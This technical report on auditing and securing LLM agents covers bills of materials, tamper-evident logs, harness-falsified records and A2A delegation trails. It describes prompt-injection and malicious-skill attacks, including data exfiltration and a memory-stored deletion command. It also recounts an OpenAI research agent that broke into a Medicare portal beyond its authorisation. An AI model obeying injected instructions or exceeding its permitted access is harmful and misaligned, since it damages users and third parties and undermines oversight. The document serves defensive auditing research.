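The similarly named Agent-BOM has a different purpose, which is to reconstruct what happened. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, define it as a graph:

*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*)

*A* is the set of agents, *V* the set of nodes, and *E* the set of directed links between nodes. The function *α* gives nodes and links attributes such as a source, a time or whether a user confirmed an action.

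The nodes form two layers. The static layer contains components that exist before a task, including models, prompts, tools, skills and long-term memory. The runtime layer contains what arises during the task, such as outside inputs, goals, decisions, actions and results. Some links join the layers, for example when a decision selects a skill or an action writes to memory. Other links record messages and tasks passed between agents.

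An audit rule has four parts. For a compromised skill, it works as follows:

1. **Starting point.** The auditor finds the node for the suspicious skill.
2. **Backward trace.** Links to its source and dependencies help establish where it came from.
3. **Forward trace.** Links from the skill lead to the decisions that selected it and the actions that followed.
4. **Verdict.** The rule reports a supply-chain attack if the skill is untrusted or malicious, the agent loaded and selected it, and it affected the agent's behaviour or surroundings.

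Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM in OpenClaw with GPT-5. In one of four case studies, they installed a weather skill that secretly read sensitive files, sent their contents to an outside address, and deleted local resources. Agent-BOM's graph connected a weather request to the agent's choice of skill, the command that ran the skill's code, and the data that left the computer.

In another case, a message disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the command in memory as a user preference and ran it in a later session. An ordinary log of that later session might record only the deletion, but the graph also linked it to the original message. In the remaining cases, a tampered message misled two agents in turn, and a malicious agent caused another to send email without permission.

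These cases show that Agent-BOM can represent quite complicated attacks, but they don't establish an error rate, because the researchers staged all four and report no comparable test on harmless activity. Agent-BOM also assumes that nobody has tampered with the monitoring data. If a framework doesn't expose its memory writes or messages, the graph will have gaps.

Cause and effect were also unusually easy to trace in the memory case because the same deletion command appeared in both the memory entry and the tool call. A skill that told the accounts agent to ignore differences below 5% would leave no matching text in the payment request. The graph could show that the agent read the skill before it requested a payment, but not that the 5% rule caused the request. The model's recorded reasoning might include the rule, but such explanations are not always accurate.

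### Evidence that flawed code ran

For ordinary flaws in legitimate software, a company needs to know whether an attacker could exploit them in its own system. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI*, attach runtime evidence to a bill of materials to answer this. Their system classifies a flaw as exploitable only if it passes three tests:

- **Presence:** the bill contains the flawed component.
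- **Activation:** monitoring shows that the workload used it.
- **Feasibility:** the environment permits the attack, for example by allowing the network connection it needs.

Suppose attackers can exploit a flaw in the unpack library only through an outgoing connection. If the accounts agent's sandbox blocks such connections, the system labels the agent "Not Affected" and issues a signed VEX statement with the reason. It also records hashes of the models, prompts, software and security rules so that someone can repeat the assessment under the same conditions. The results were identical in 100 repeated runs.

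Radanliev and colleagues tested the system on about 10,000 component entries. About 62% came from real software containers and public software bills of materials (SBOMs), and the rest were synthetic. Matching components against lists of known flaws had a precision of 0.71 and an F1 score of 0.78. Adding runtime evidence and security rules raised precision to 0.96 and F1 to 0.93. The additional evidence changed the verdict in 31% of cases involving AI-specific components such as models, prompts and tool connectors.

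The comparison heavily favours the new system because the "correct" answers came from its own rules. The paper acknowledges that it had no independent set of flaws that people had tried to exploit. Twelve experts reviewed 250 of the results, but the paper reports how closely they agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the system. Its breakdown of the improvement is also inconsistent, since the separate gains in precision total at least 27 percentage points while the overall gain is 25.

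A bigger concern is that the rules tended towards "Not Affected" when the researchers removed some of the monitoring data. The paper calls this conservative, but for a defender it is the riskier error, since a broken monitor can make a flawed component look safe. Also, a function that the accounts agent didn't use on Monday may run on Friday, when a supplier sends an unusual file.

*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026) uses safer labels for flaws: "Not Affected", "Affected: Mitigated", "Affected: Requires Review" and "Under Investigation". The last label covers missing or conflicting evidence. The paper's system takes three snapshots of the software during each run and merges them to catch components that load late. The researchers tested it on statistical jobs, such as anonymising data and fitting a regression, so the results don't establish how well it would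 handle a language-model agent. Its "MCP" and "A2A" modules are unrelated to the protocols of those names.

### When the skill turns out to be malicious

Suppose that the registry announces that invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0 is malicious and publishes its hash. The company has several agents, and it keeps dated copies of their bills of materials. Its security team could run a query like this:

```
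Find every agent whose current or archived bill
  contains a skill with the published hash.

For each agent found, list:
  its owner and the dates it had the skill
  its tools and the credentials they use
  the memory it can write to
  every agent it sends messages or tasks to
```

In this example, the query finds the accounts agent and a purchasing agent that had the skill until last month. A search of only current bills would have missed the purchasing agent, whose credentials may also have been stolen. For the accounts agent, the query returns the credentials for the mailbox and the file store, the key that signs payment requests, and the company that runs the second agent.

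The team should then query for any other agents that use those credentials. It should also search by the skill's name and publisher, since the attacker may have published slightly different versions or other malicious skills.

No single proposal supports the whole query. SkillFortify's inventory could help find the skill. Agent-BOM has links from agents to skills, tools and other agents, but no node type for credentials. AgentRiskBOM records the scope of credentials. The team would need to combine these details and identify each agent the same way across all three.

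The results are enough to begin the response. The team can disable the skill, replace the credentials and ask the partner to hold recent payment requests. But the list establishes only what the skill *could* have reached. Finding out what it did requires records of events:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Did the agent open the skill's instructions, and when? | Reads of the skill's files |
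| Did `reconcile.py` run, and which files did it open? | Processes and file access |
| Did any data leave, and where did it go? | Outgoing connections and email |
| Which payment requests followed? | Tool calls and messages to the second agent |
| Did the skill leave instructions in memory? | Memory writes, with their source and time |
| Did the partner make a fraudulent payment? | The partner's own records |

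If the agent never opened the skill's full instructions, it is less likely to have been compromised, but the skill's description was still in its system prompt. Deleting the skill may not be enough, because an instruction saved in memory can take effect in a later session, as the OpenClaw case shows. The team should therefore review anything the agent saved while the skill was installed.

Radanliev's "Not Affected" label may be a good reason to postpone fixing an accidental flaw, but a malicious skill should be removed even if its code has never run.

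Without the necessary logs, the company would have to check every payment made since the skill was installed. AgentRiskBOM's logging fields could have shown the department before the incident that these logs were missing.

### How close the proposals are to a standard

None of these proposals is a standard yet, but some build on existing ones:

| Proposal | Purpose | Evaluation | Link to existing standards |
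|---|---|---|---|
| Chu's agent bill of materials | Provide a reference format | 12 unit tests | Own schema, written in JSON |
| SkillFortify's inventory | List skills | Main tests cover detection and version selection | Uses CycloneDX |
| AgentRiskBOM | Record an agent's powers and readiness for an investigation | 13 agents, 33 staged changes | Own schema that refers to existing bills |
| Agent-BOM | Reconstruct an incident | Four staged attacks | Own graph format |
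| Radanliev's runtime bills | Decide whether a flaw is exploitable | Component data with self-generated labels; statistical jobs | Extend CycloneDX and SPDX; produce VEX statements |

SkillFortify's inventory is the easiest to adopt because CycloneDX tools already exist. Radanliev's systems output their findings in the Common Security Advisory Framework, a format for security advisories that became an international standard in 2025. The fields for runtime evidence are the researchers' own additions, so other tools would need new code to interpret them.

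Dutta and Moharir propose making AgentRiskBOM a profile, a set of agent-specific fields that works alongside existing bills of materials. This seems realistic, since a standards body could adopt the fields without replacing SPDX or CycloneDX. The body would first have to agree on definitions for the autonomy levels and tool tiers.

Agent-BOM is probably the furthest from general use. Its graph format is meant to work across frameworks, but each framework may need its own software to collect the data. Developers would also have to agree on what counts as a "decision" and when one event "influences" another.

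### When the list is out of date

An agent that finds and installs components during a task can make its bill of materials out of date within minutes. Comparing bills before each release, as AgentRiskBOM allows, won't catch these components because the agent installs them after the release.

The runtime proposals partly address this problem. Agent-BOM can add events and newly loaded components as monitoring reports them, and Radanliev's three snapshots catch some software that loads late. Radanliev's system missed such software when its runtime monitoring module was removed. Runtime records still omit anything the monitoring misses, and they may arrive after a malicious component has done its damage.

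A stricter approach is to have the harness refuse any component that is not on the approved list, which keeps the list of installed components accurate. This suits the accounts agent, which does the same narrow job every day. It would seriously restrict a research agent that has to find new tools, so the research agent needs runtime records and a well-isolated sandbox instead. Neither approach gives a complete view of remote MCP servers or partners' agents, because their operators can change them without notice.

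### What a full list could reveal to attackers

A detailed bill could also help an attacker. It might reveal an outdated library, a payment tool that needs no approval or an agent with poor logging. AgentRiskBOM is especially sensitive because it records weaknesses that an attacker would otherwise have to find.

To limit what it reveals, AgentRiskBOM can store the hash of a prompt instead of its text, and the person filling it in can mark fields as unknown. Dutta and Moharir say that companies need not disclose raw prompts, confidential documents or execution records. A hash protects a short or standard prompt less well, since an attacker can guess the wording and check whether the hash matches. Hashing the prompt also can't hide a missing approval step that another field reports.

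The company can also restrict who sees the list. The security team needs the full list, while a customer may need only the components, their versions and a contact for security problems. Access to Agent-BOM's runtime graph needs to be even more restricted because the graph can contain the text of emails, memories and messages.

Not keeping a bill of materials would offer limited protection. The ClawHavoc attackers published fake tools and waited for people to install them, so they did not need an inventory of any victim's systems.

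## Audit logs and how tampering is detected

If invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0 turns out to be malicious, the accounts department will have to use its audit log to find out what the skill did. An audit log is a record of events kept so that someone else can later establish what happened. It has to contain the right details, and the people relying on it must be able to tell whether anyone has changed them.

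### What one record should contain

Suppose the accounts agent has matched an invoice to its order and asks the partner company's agent to pay it. The harness could record that one action like this:

```
sequence: 4127
time: 2026-09-14T09:32:07Z
agent: accounts-agent
acting_for: accounts department
model: example-large, version 2026-08-15
skill: invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0, sha256:a41c...
input:
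  - invoice 2091: email attachment, untrusted, sha256:77b0...
  - purchase order 5518: file store, trusted, sha256:c9e2...
proposed_action: request_payment, 8420.00 EUR, supplier 311
policy_check: payment-rules version 7, needs approval
approval: J. Martin, 09:31:48, text shown sha256:1f6d...,
  signature ed25519:...
executed_action: request_payment, 8420.00 EUR, supplier 311
result: partner opened task 88f3, state "working"
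previous_hash: sha256:5d1e...
```

Most of this follows *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), which has separate fields for what the model proposed and what the harness ran. If the amounts in the two fields differed, an investigator would know that the change happened after the model produced its output. The approval field includes the text that the approver saw, because an approval means little if the screen showed 842 euros and the action used a different amount. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signature that ties the approver to that particular action.

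They leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models and versions, it may contain private material, and some providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. The 2023 black box recorder, by contrast, was meant to store every component's intermediate data.

Many existing logs lack basic fields. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran stored agent logs through a monitor that checks sequences of actions against safety rules. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. With general rules, the monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because it lacked the information to distinguish them from attacks.

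### Linking records with hashes

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each record gets a hash that depends on the record itself and on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

*H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, and ‖ means the two pieces are joined end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀. The harness must write each record in exactly one way, because reordering the fields would change the hash. Agent Flight Recorder uses a strict binary format for this purpose.

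Take a log of four records:

- ***r*₁:** The agent opens invoice 2091.
- ***r*₂:** `reconcile.py` reports a difference of 400 euros.
- ***r*₃:** The agent requests payment in full.
- ***r*₄:** The partner's agent reports that it has paid.

Someone who wants to hide the mistake changes *r*₂ to "totals agree". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a different value for *h*₂ and knows that something is wrong. Replacing the stored *h*₂ as well only moves the problem along, because the new *h*₂ and *r*₃ no longer give the stored *h*₃. But an attacker with full access to the log has better options:

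| What the attacker does | Auditor has only the log | Auditor also has *h*₄ from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Changes *r*₂ | Detected at *h*₂ | Detected |
| Changes *r*₂ and *h*₂ | Detected at *h*₃ | Detected |
| Deletes *r*₄ and *h*₄ | Not detected; the first three records still fit | Detected; the chain ends too early |
| Changes *r*₂ and recomputes *h*₂, *h*₃ and *h*₄ | Not detected; the whole chain fits | Detected; the new *h*₄ is different |

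The hash function is public, so anyone can build a valid chain over false records. A copy of the latest hash protects against a complete rewrite if the attacker can't reach it. The accounts department could send this hash to its outside auditor every hour. An intruder could then rewrite or delete records without the auditor noticing only if the agent had made them after the last hash was sent.

Secret keys can also protect older entries. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1999 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey in which the key changes as the log grows, so an attacker who takes over the computer can't use the current key to alter earlier entries undetected. Neither method protects entries written after the takeover, because the attacker controls what goes into them.

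### Proving one entry among a million

A chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check only one payment. To confirm that the first of a million records belongs to the chain, the auditor must process every later record, including some that may concern other suppliers.

A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With the four records above, the log's operator first hashes each record to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then computes *H*(*a* ‖ *b*) and *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), and hashes those two together to get the root. To prove that *r*₂ is in the tree without revealing the other three records, the operator supplies *r*₂, *a* and *H*(*c* ‖ *d*). The auditor hashes *r*₂ to get *b*, computes *H*(*a* ‖ *b*), hashes that together with *H*(*c* ‖ *d*), and checks that the result matches the root.

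Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is 640 bytes.

Transparency logs build on this structure. The log's operator regularly signs the current root and can supply two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, as above. A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries to the end of an older version of the log. Web browsers rely on such logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

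The operator could still keep two versions of the log and show a different one to each auditor. Both would pass every check. The auditors can detect this only by comparing the roots they received.

Xing and colleagues apply these ideas to conversations between people and language models. A simple chain doesn't suit these conversations well, because users edit old questions, ask for new answers and delete whole conversations. In their system, each exchange belongs to a chain, the chains of a conversation form a tree, and all of a user's conversations form a larger tree. Both the user and the service sign the root of the larger tree, so neither can later replace the history without contradicting its own signature. The user's devices also compare signed roots to detect whether the service has shown them different versions. In a test with 21 KB of text, the added security data took up 0.9% of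 the storage.

### Agent Flight Recorder's design and tests

Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain with Merkle trees and publishes a small part of the result. It works in four steps:

1. The recorder intercepts each tool call, writes it in the structured format and adds it to a hash chain.
2. After a batch of events (100 in the main test), it builds a Merkle tree over the batch.
3. It hashes the tree's root together with the result for the previous batch. A missing batch therefore leaves a visible gap.
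4. It publishes this 32-byte value, with a pointer to the previous one, on a public blockchain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare the blockchain with signed summaries, transparency logs and commercial timestamping services. All of these can protect a log, and the alternatives may be simpler. A public blockchain has the advantage that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. A company that only wants to audit itself can use a hash chain and storage that doesn't allow overwriting. For the accounts department, which already has an auditor, the hourly email would probably be enough.

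They tested five versions of the system, each adding one layer to the last:

| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Tampering detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | None |
| Structured fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | None |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% of edits and deletions, all reordering |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | All edits, deletions and reordering |
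| With blockchain | 47.6 µs | 512 | All of these, and alternative histories |

The detection rate was 90% because the researchers tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events, and the chain missed the change to the final event. In their design, each event stores the hash of the event before it, so there was no later hash to expose that change.

A perfect detection rate in this test mainly confirms that the software implements the mathematics correctly. The result also depends on the auditor having the published values and on a copy of the log existing outside the compromised computer.

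At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but shorten the period that an intruder could rewrite. With batches of 100 and one event per second, that period is 100 seconds. Preparing a transaction takes about 30 milliseconds and could in practice happen in the background.

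The structured fields also made searches more precise. When the researchers searched the plain log by keyword for one particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the proper field returned only the right event. This comparison favors the new system, because a mature logging product would offer better tools than keyword search. Still, for the accounts department, good fields may save more time in an investigation than the blockchain would.

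### Recording what the agent passes on and compresses

Agent Flight Recorder concentrates on tool calls, but Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures start when the harness moves information from one place to another. Suppose a manager tells the accounts agent to phone suppliers before paying into a new bank account. After many invoices, the harness summarises the earlier conversation to save space, and the summary leaves out the instruction. The tool log would show a payment without a phone call, but not where the instruction was lost.

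Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the users' constraints. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model in another study, merging old entries removed the limits on how far the agent should trust them.

In their November 2026 paper they place an audit point at each of eight transfers:

| Transfer | What happens | Main things to record |
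|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads an email, file or tool result | Source, trust label and hash |
| Context assembly | The harness builds the model's input | Hashes of rule files, tool descriptions and recalled memories |
| Compaction | The harness replaces older text with a summary | Constraints kept and dropped, link to the full text |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later | Source, writer and trust label |
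| Consolidation | The harness merges stored memories | Which entries it merged, their authority, any it revoked |
| Action | The agent calls a tool | Arguments, approval, time, number of times that approval has run |
| Rollback | The harness undoes a failed attempt | What it restored, and which effects it couldn't undo |
| Delegation | The agent gives a task to another agent | Task, permissions passed on, returned result |

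When an agent retries a task or restarts after a crash, one approval can authorise the same action several times. If that action is a payment, the department would want the harness to block the second payment, which it can do by checking the count in the action row.

Ordinary code can make most of these checks, for example by comparing hashes or looking for an invoice number in the summary. It can't reliably tell whether a paraphrase preserves the manager's instruction, so that check needs a language model. The model takes longer and could itself be a target for prompt injection. Shah and Kathrotia suggest extracting the user's constraints before the agent reads any untrusted material. The model then checks the summary against this fixed list, and ordinary code blocks the summary if a constraint has been lost.

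They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of them with a deliberate fault:

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tracing format (OpenTelemetry) | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| All eight audit points, ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| All eight audit points, with model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

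The researchers chose the six types of fault, and their records have fields for exactly those types, so the gap would probably be smaller on real failures. Removing the links between inputs and outputs was a more informative test. Without them, the system traced only 48.3% of faults to the right step, so the links seem to be the part most worth adding to an existing log.

Shah and Kathrotia also state that hash-chained logs added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, the same wording as in the abstract of their source, Agent Flight Recorder. But the detailed results above show that these are totals. The plain log took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. On a small set of real coding runs, it added about 14 microseconds.

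Their own software took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds per transfer, with compaction the slowest, and its records averaged 524 bytes. A thousand transfers would therefore produce about half a megabyte, not counting the full emails and documents that the records refer to. A model call usually takes a second or more, so neither system would noticeably slow down an agent. The model-based checks would, because each one adds a model call.

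### Who can check the harness's own record

A hash chain protects a log's integrity, meaning that the records are the ones the harness originally wrote, but it doesn't ensure that they are complete or true. If a skill's script contacts a server by a route the recorder doesn't monitor, the connection will be missing from the log and the chain will still be intact. The chain will also be intact if the harness writes a false record.

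In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent. They gave its harness a hash chain and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any attack. When a model sends the coding agent SWE-agent several tool calls at once, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar gap affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs, and nothing in the saved files revealed it. Across all five harnesses in the study, the researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading.

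Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote the log.

It might seem that a careful reader would notice a false record. The researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked three language models and a group of people whether each record had been altered:

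| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the same models correctly identified the software fault that an agent had worked on. A log can therefore be very useful for finding an honest mistake but poor evidence in a dispute.

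The researchers' remedy is a second record that the harness doesn't control. A separate program logs everything that passes between the harness and the model, along with process starts and file changes. Software then compares the two records to find events that the harness omitted and suspect entries that appear only in the harness's record.

For one set of runs, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before any records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about invented text in 84 unaltered records, but it did find real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exceptions after seeing the results.

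The second record can also miss tampering. In one experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the traffic to the model contained the same false result. The second record exposed the change only because the separate logger had noted the test program's error code. `reconcile.py` would probably exit normally whether or not the totals agreed, so its exit code wouldn't expose a harness that changed its output.

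An operator who controls both records can falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched the second record exactly. The accounts department uses a hosted model, so it could ask its provider to keep such copies for a fixed period. The email server's log would be another record made outside the harness. The provider's copies and the server log are both easier to obtain than a new agent framework.

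### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring once it is in use.

Under Article 19, the provider of a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use such a system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

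These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which The National Law Review described in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), took effect six days earlier and postponed them:

- **2 December 2027:** systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028:** AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices

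Matching supplier invoices isn't on the list of sensitive uses, so the accounts agent would probably not be high-risk. If the company used a similar agent to screen job applicants, it would have to prepare for the 2027 date.

Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A company could comply with that article using a log that its own administrator can edit. The six-month minimum may also be too short for agents with memory. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping a record of a memory's source for as long as the memory itself. If the accounts agent saved a supplier's new bank details in January and used them in September, a log that went back only six months wouldn't show where the details came from.

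### The privacy cost of full records

A complete log would hold a second copy of the department's emails and bank details, and an attacker who couldn't get into the mailbox might find the log easier to reach.

Agent Flight Recorder reduces this risk by keeping the contents of events out of the chain. The chain holds a hash of each event and a few details, such as the time and the tool's name. The contents can be encrypted and stored elsewhere, with a different key for each event. An auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys. The auditor can decrypt those events and check them against the published values, but can't read the rest.

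A master secret generates a key for each batch, and the batch key generates the keys for its events. This is convenient for storage, but anyone who obtains a batch key, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch.

The same arrangement complicates deletion. Removing an entry would break the chain, so the operator destroys its key instead, which leaves the contents in place but unreadable. Deleting one event's key is not enough while the batch key can regenerate it. The paper's formula also lets the master secret regenerate the batch key, so a real deletion has to deal with the master secret too. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their method satisfies the EU's data protection law, partly because the remaining details might still identify someone.

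Hashed account numbers are as easy to guess as short hashed prompts. Shah and Kathrotia suggest hashes that depend on a secret key, which prevent guessing as long as the key stays secret. For agents that work from screenshots, they suggest blacking out personal data before storing the images. These agents also need the most storage, since a thousand full screenshots can take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

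The accounts department could keep the chain and basic details for several years, but the full contents only while it might need them to investigate a payment.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare. OpenAI had records of what the agent did but didn't discover the break-in until August.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released by the Australian parliament. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent gained access to the Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a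 OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the data were aggregate figures with no personal information.

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare portal incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it was reviewing earlier activity because of the July attack on Hugging Face. Without that attack, the records of the Medicare incident might have gone unread for much longer.

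The delay had three parts:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | The records existed, but OpenAI hadn't recognised the break-in |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email was waiting in an inbox for public tip-offs |

Better logging wouldn't have shortened the last two periods. For the first, the log alone gave no protection, because the agent had finished and the flaw in the portal remained open to anyone else who found it.

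Afterwards, though, the records let OpenAI tell the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. The model had also read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Without these records, OpenAI might never have been able to describe the method.

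OpenAI also reported "no evidence" that the model had accessed patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. That is less reassuring if the log missed some of what the agent did, which outsiders can't judge. The portal's own server logs could provide the second account that Dai and colleagues recommend. But the government's systems hadn't detected the break-in either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government later published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings. Outsiders therefore can't compare the two sides' evidence.

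In July, before OpenAI discovered the break-in, Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), advised organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and ways to interrupt an agent, as well as logging.

OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae doesn't specify whether the 48 hours began with the access or with the alarm, but either way it was a great improvement on the earlier 83 days.

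Companies have so far decided for themselves whether to give such notice. Australia plans to make reporting mandatory in legislation due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This could shorten the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but companies would still need to notice the incident in their own logs first.

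Instead of reading every record each day, the accounts department could set alarms for connections to unfamiliar addresses, payments to changed bank details and missing sequence numbers, and have someone compare the agent's payment requests with the bank statement every morning. The alarms should go to a person on duty. OpenAI's email waited a day and a half because the agency checked that inbox only once a day.

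## Auditing communication between agents

When the accounts agent sends a payment request to the partner company's agent, the department's log covers only part of what follows. The partner's systems check the request and instruct the bank, and the partner keeps its own log of those steps. If a payment goes wrong, someone has to join the two logs, which is often harder than expected.

### Why two logs don't add up

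The first obstacle is identifying who made a request and on whose behalf. The department's log shows that accounts-agent requested the payment and J. Martin approved it, but the partner's log may show only the credential of the gateway that forwarded the request. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the caller a server authenticates may be a coordinating service acting for a particular user.

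Authority also changes as one party passes it on. J. Martin may approve many kinds of payment, the accounts agent may request this one, and the partner's agent may be able to move any money in the company's account. Neither log alone shows whether the payment stayed within the authority J. Martin gave.

The third obstacle is that neither side sees the other's reasoning. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. All three logs could be accurate and still not show which agent dropped the word "cheap". OWASP's entry on communication between agents mostly concerns forged or altered messages, but every message in this example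 could be genuine.

### What A2A provides

More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. The protocol gives both sides some common reference points:

| Feature | Use in an audit | What it leaves to implementers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | States where to send requests and how to authenticate | Keeping a copy of the card used for each request |
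| Card signature | Ties the card to a key | Whether to sign, whether to check, and whose keys to trust |
| Task identifier | Gives both sides one name for a piece of work | Naming a request before the server has opened a task |
| Context identifier | Groups related tasks | Whether to use it at all |
| Authentication | Shows which credential made the request | Issuing credentials, and recording the person behind them |
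| Metadata field | Can carry extra identifiers | What to put in it |

Card signatures matter because the client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the server. *Card Signing*, from the documentation of the agent framework AG2, explains that someone who substitutes a false card could redirect requests to another host or remove the authentication requirement. Signing and checking are separate options in AG2, so a signed card gives no protection if the client never checks the signature.

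Version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol required servers to authenticate every request and left the two parties to arrange the credentials. Version 1.0 also requires an authorisation check on every operation. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) adds that the server must make this check before any search that could reveal whether a task exists.

Version 1.0 also introduced an operation for listing tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation presents it as a way to recover work after a client has lost its task identifiers, but it could also help an auditor. Every night, the accounts department could list the tasks opened with its credential and compare them with its own log. A task that appears only in the partner's list could mean that someone has stolen the credential. The comparison works only if the partner's server keeps finished tasks long enough to appear in the list.

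The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* treats opacity between agents as a principle. This is sensible between companies that may be competitors, but an auditor then has to join the two agents' logs by other means.

### Linking the records

Kühlewind, who works at Ericsson, and Birkholz, of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT, propose such a means. They published the first version of their design in May 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expires after six months. The current version is dated 7 September. It defines four types of record:

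| Record | What it captures | Example from the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, approvals, refusals and dialogue between agents | J. Martin approves 8,420 euros |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits | The partner's agent may pay invoice 2091 once |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permissions, and what caused it | J. Martin withdraws the approval |
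| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it took effect | The partner's agent instructs the bank |

A shared context sent with each request links these records. It contains a trace identifier for the whole job and identifies the preceding event, the acting agent, and the person or organisation the agent is acting for. Software could carry the context in the headers of a web request or in the access token that authorises it. An auditor can collect every record with the same trace identifier and follow the references to preceding events back from the payment to the approval.

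The draft's sample records show what an auditor could find this way. In one, an agent creates a calendar entry at 10:00 using permission to write to the calendar. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user's permission changes from read-only to read and write two minutes later, at 10:02. A third shows the agent giving another agent permission to send email, though no sample shows the first agent having that permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer these as separate illustrations of the format, so the discrepancies are probably accidental, but each would need an explanation in a real trail.

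Two optional mechanisms make the records more trustworthy:

- **Attestation** provides evidence of which software was running, and in what configuration, when it made a record. It can reveal that someone replaced the recorder with a modified version.
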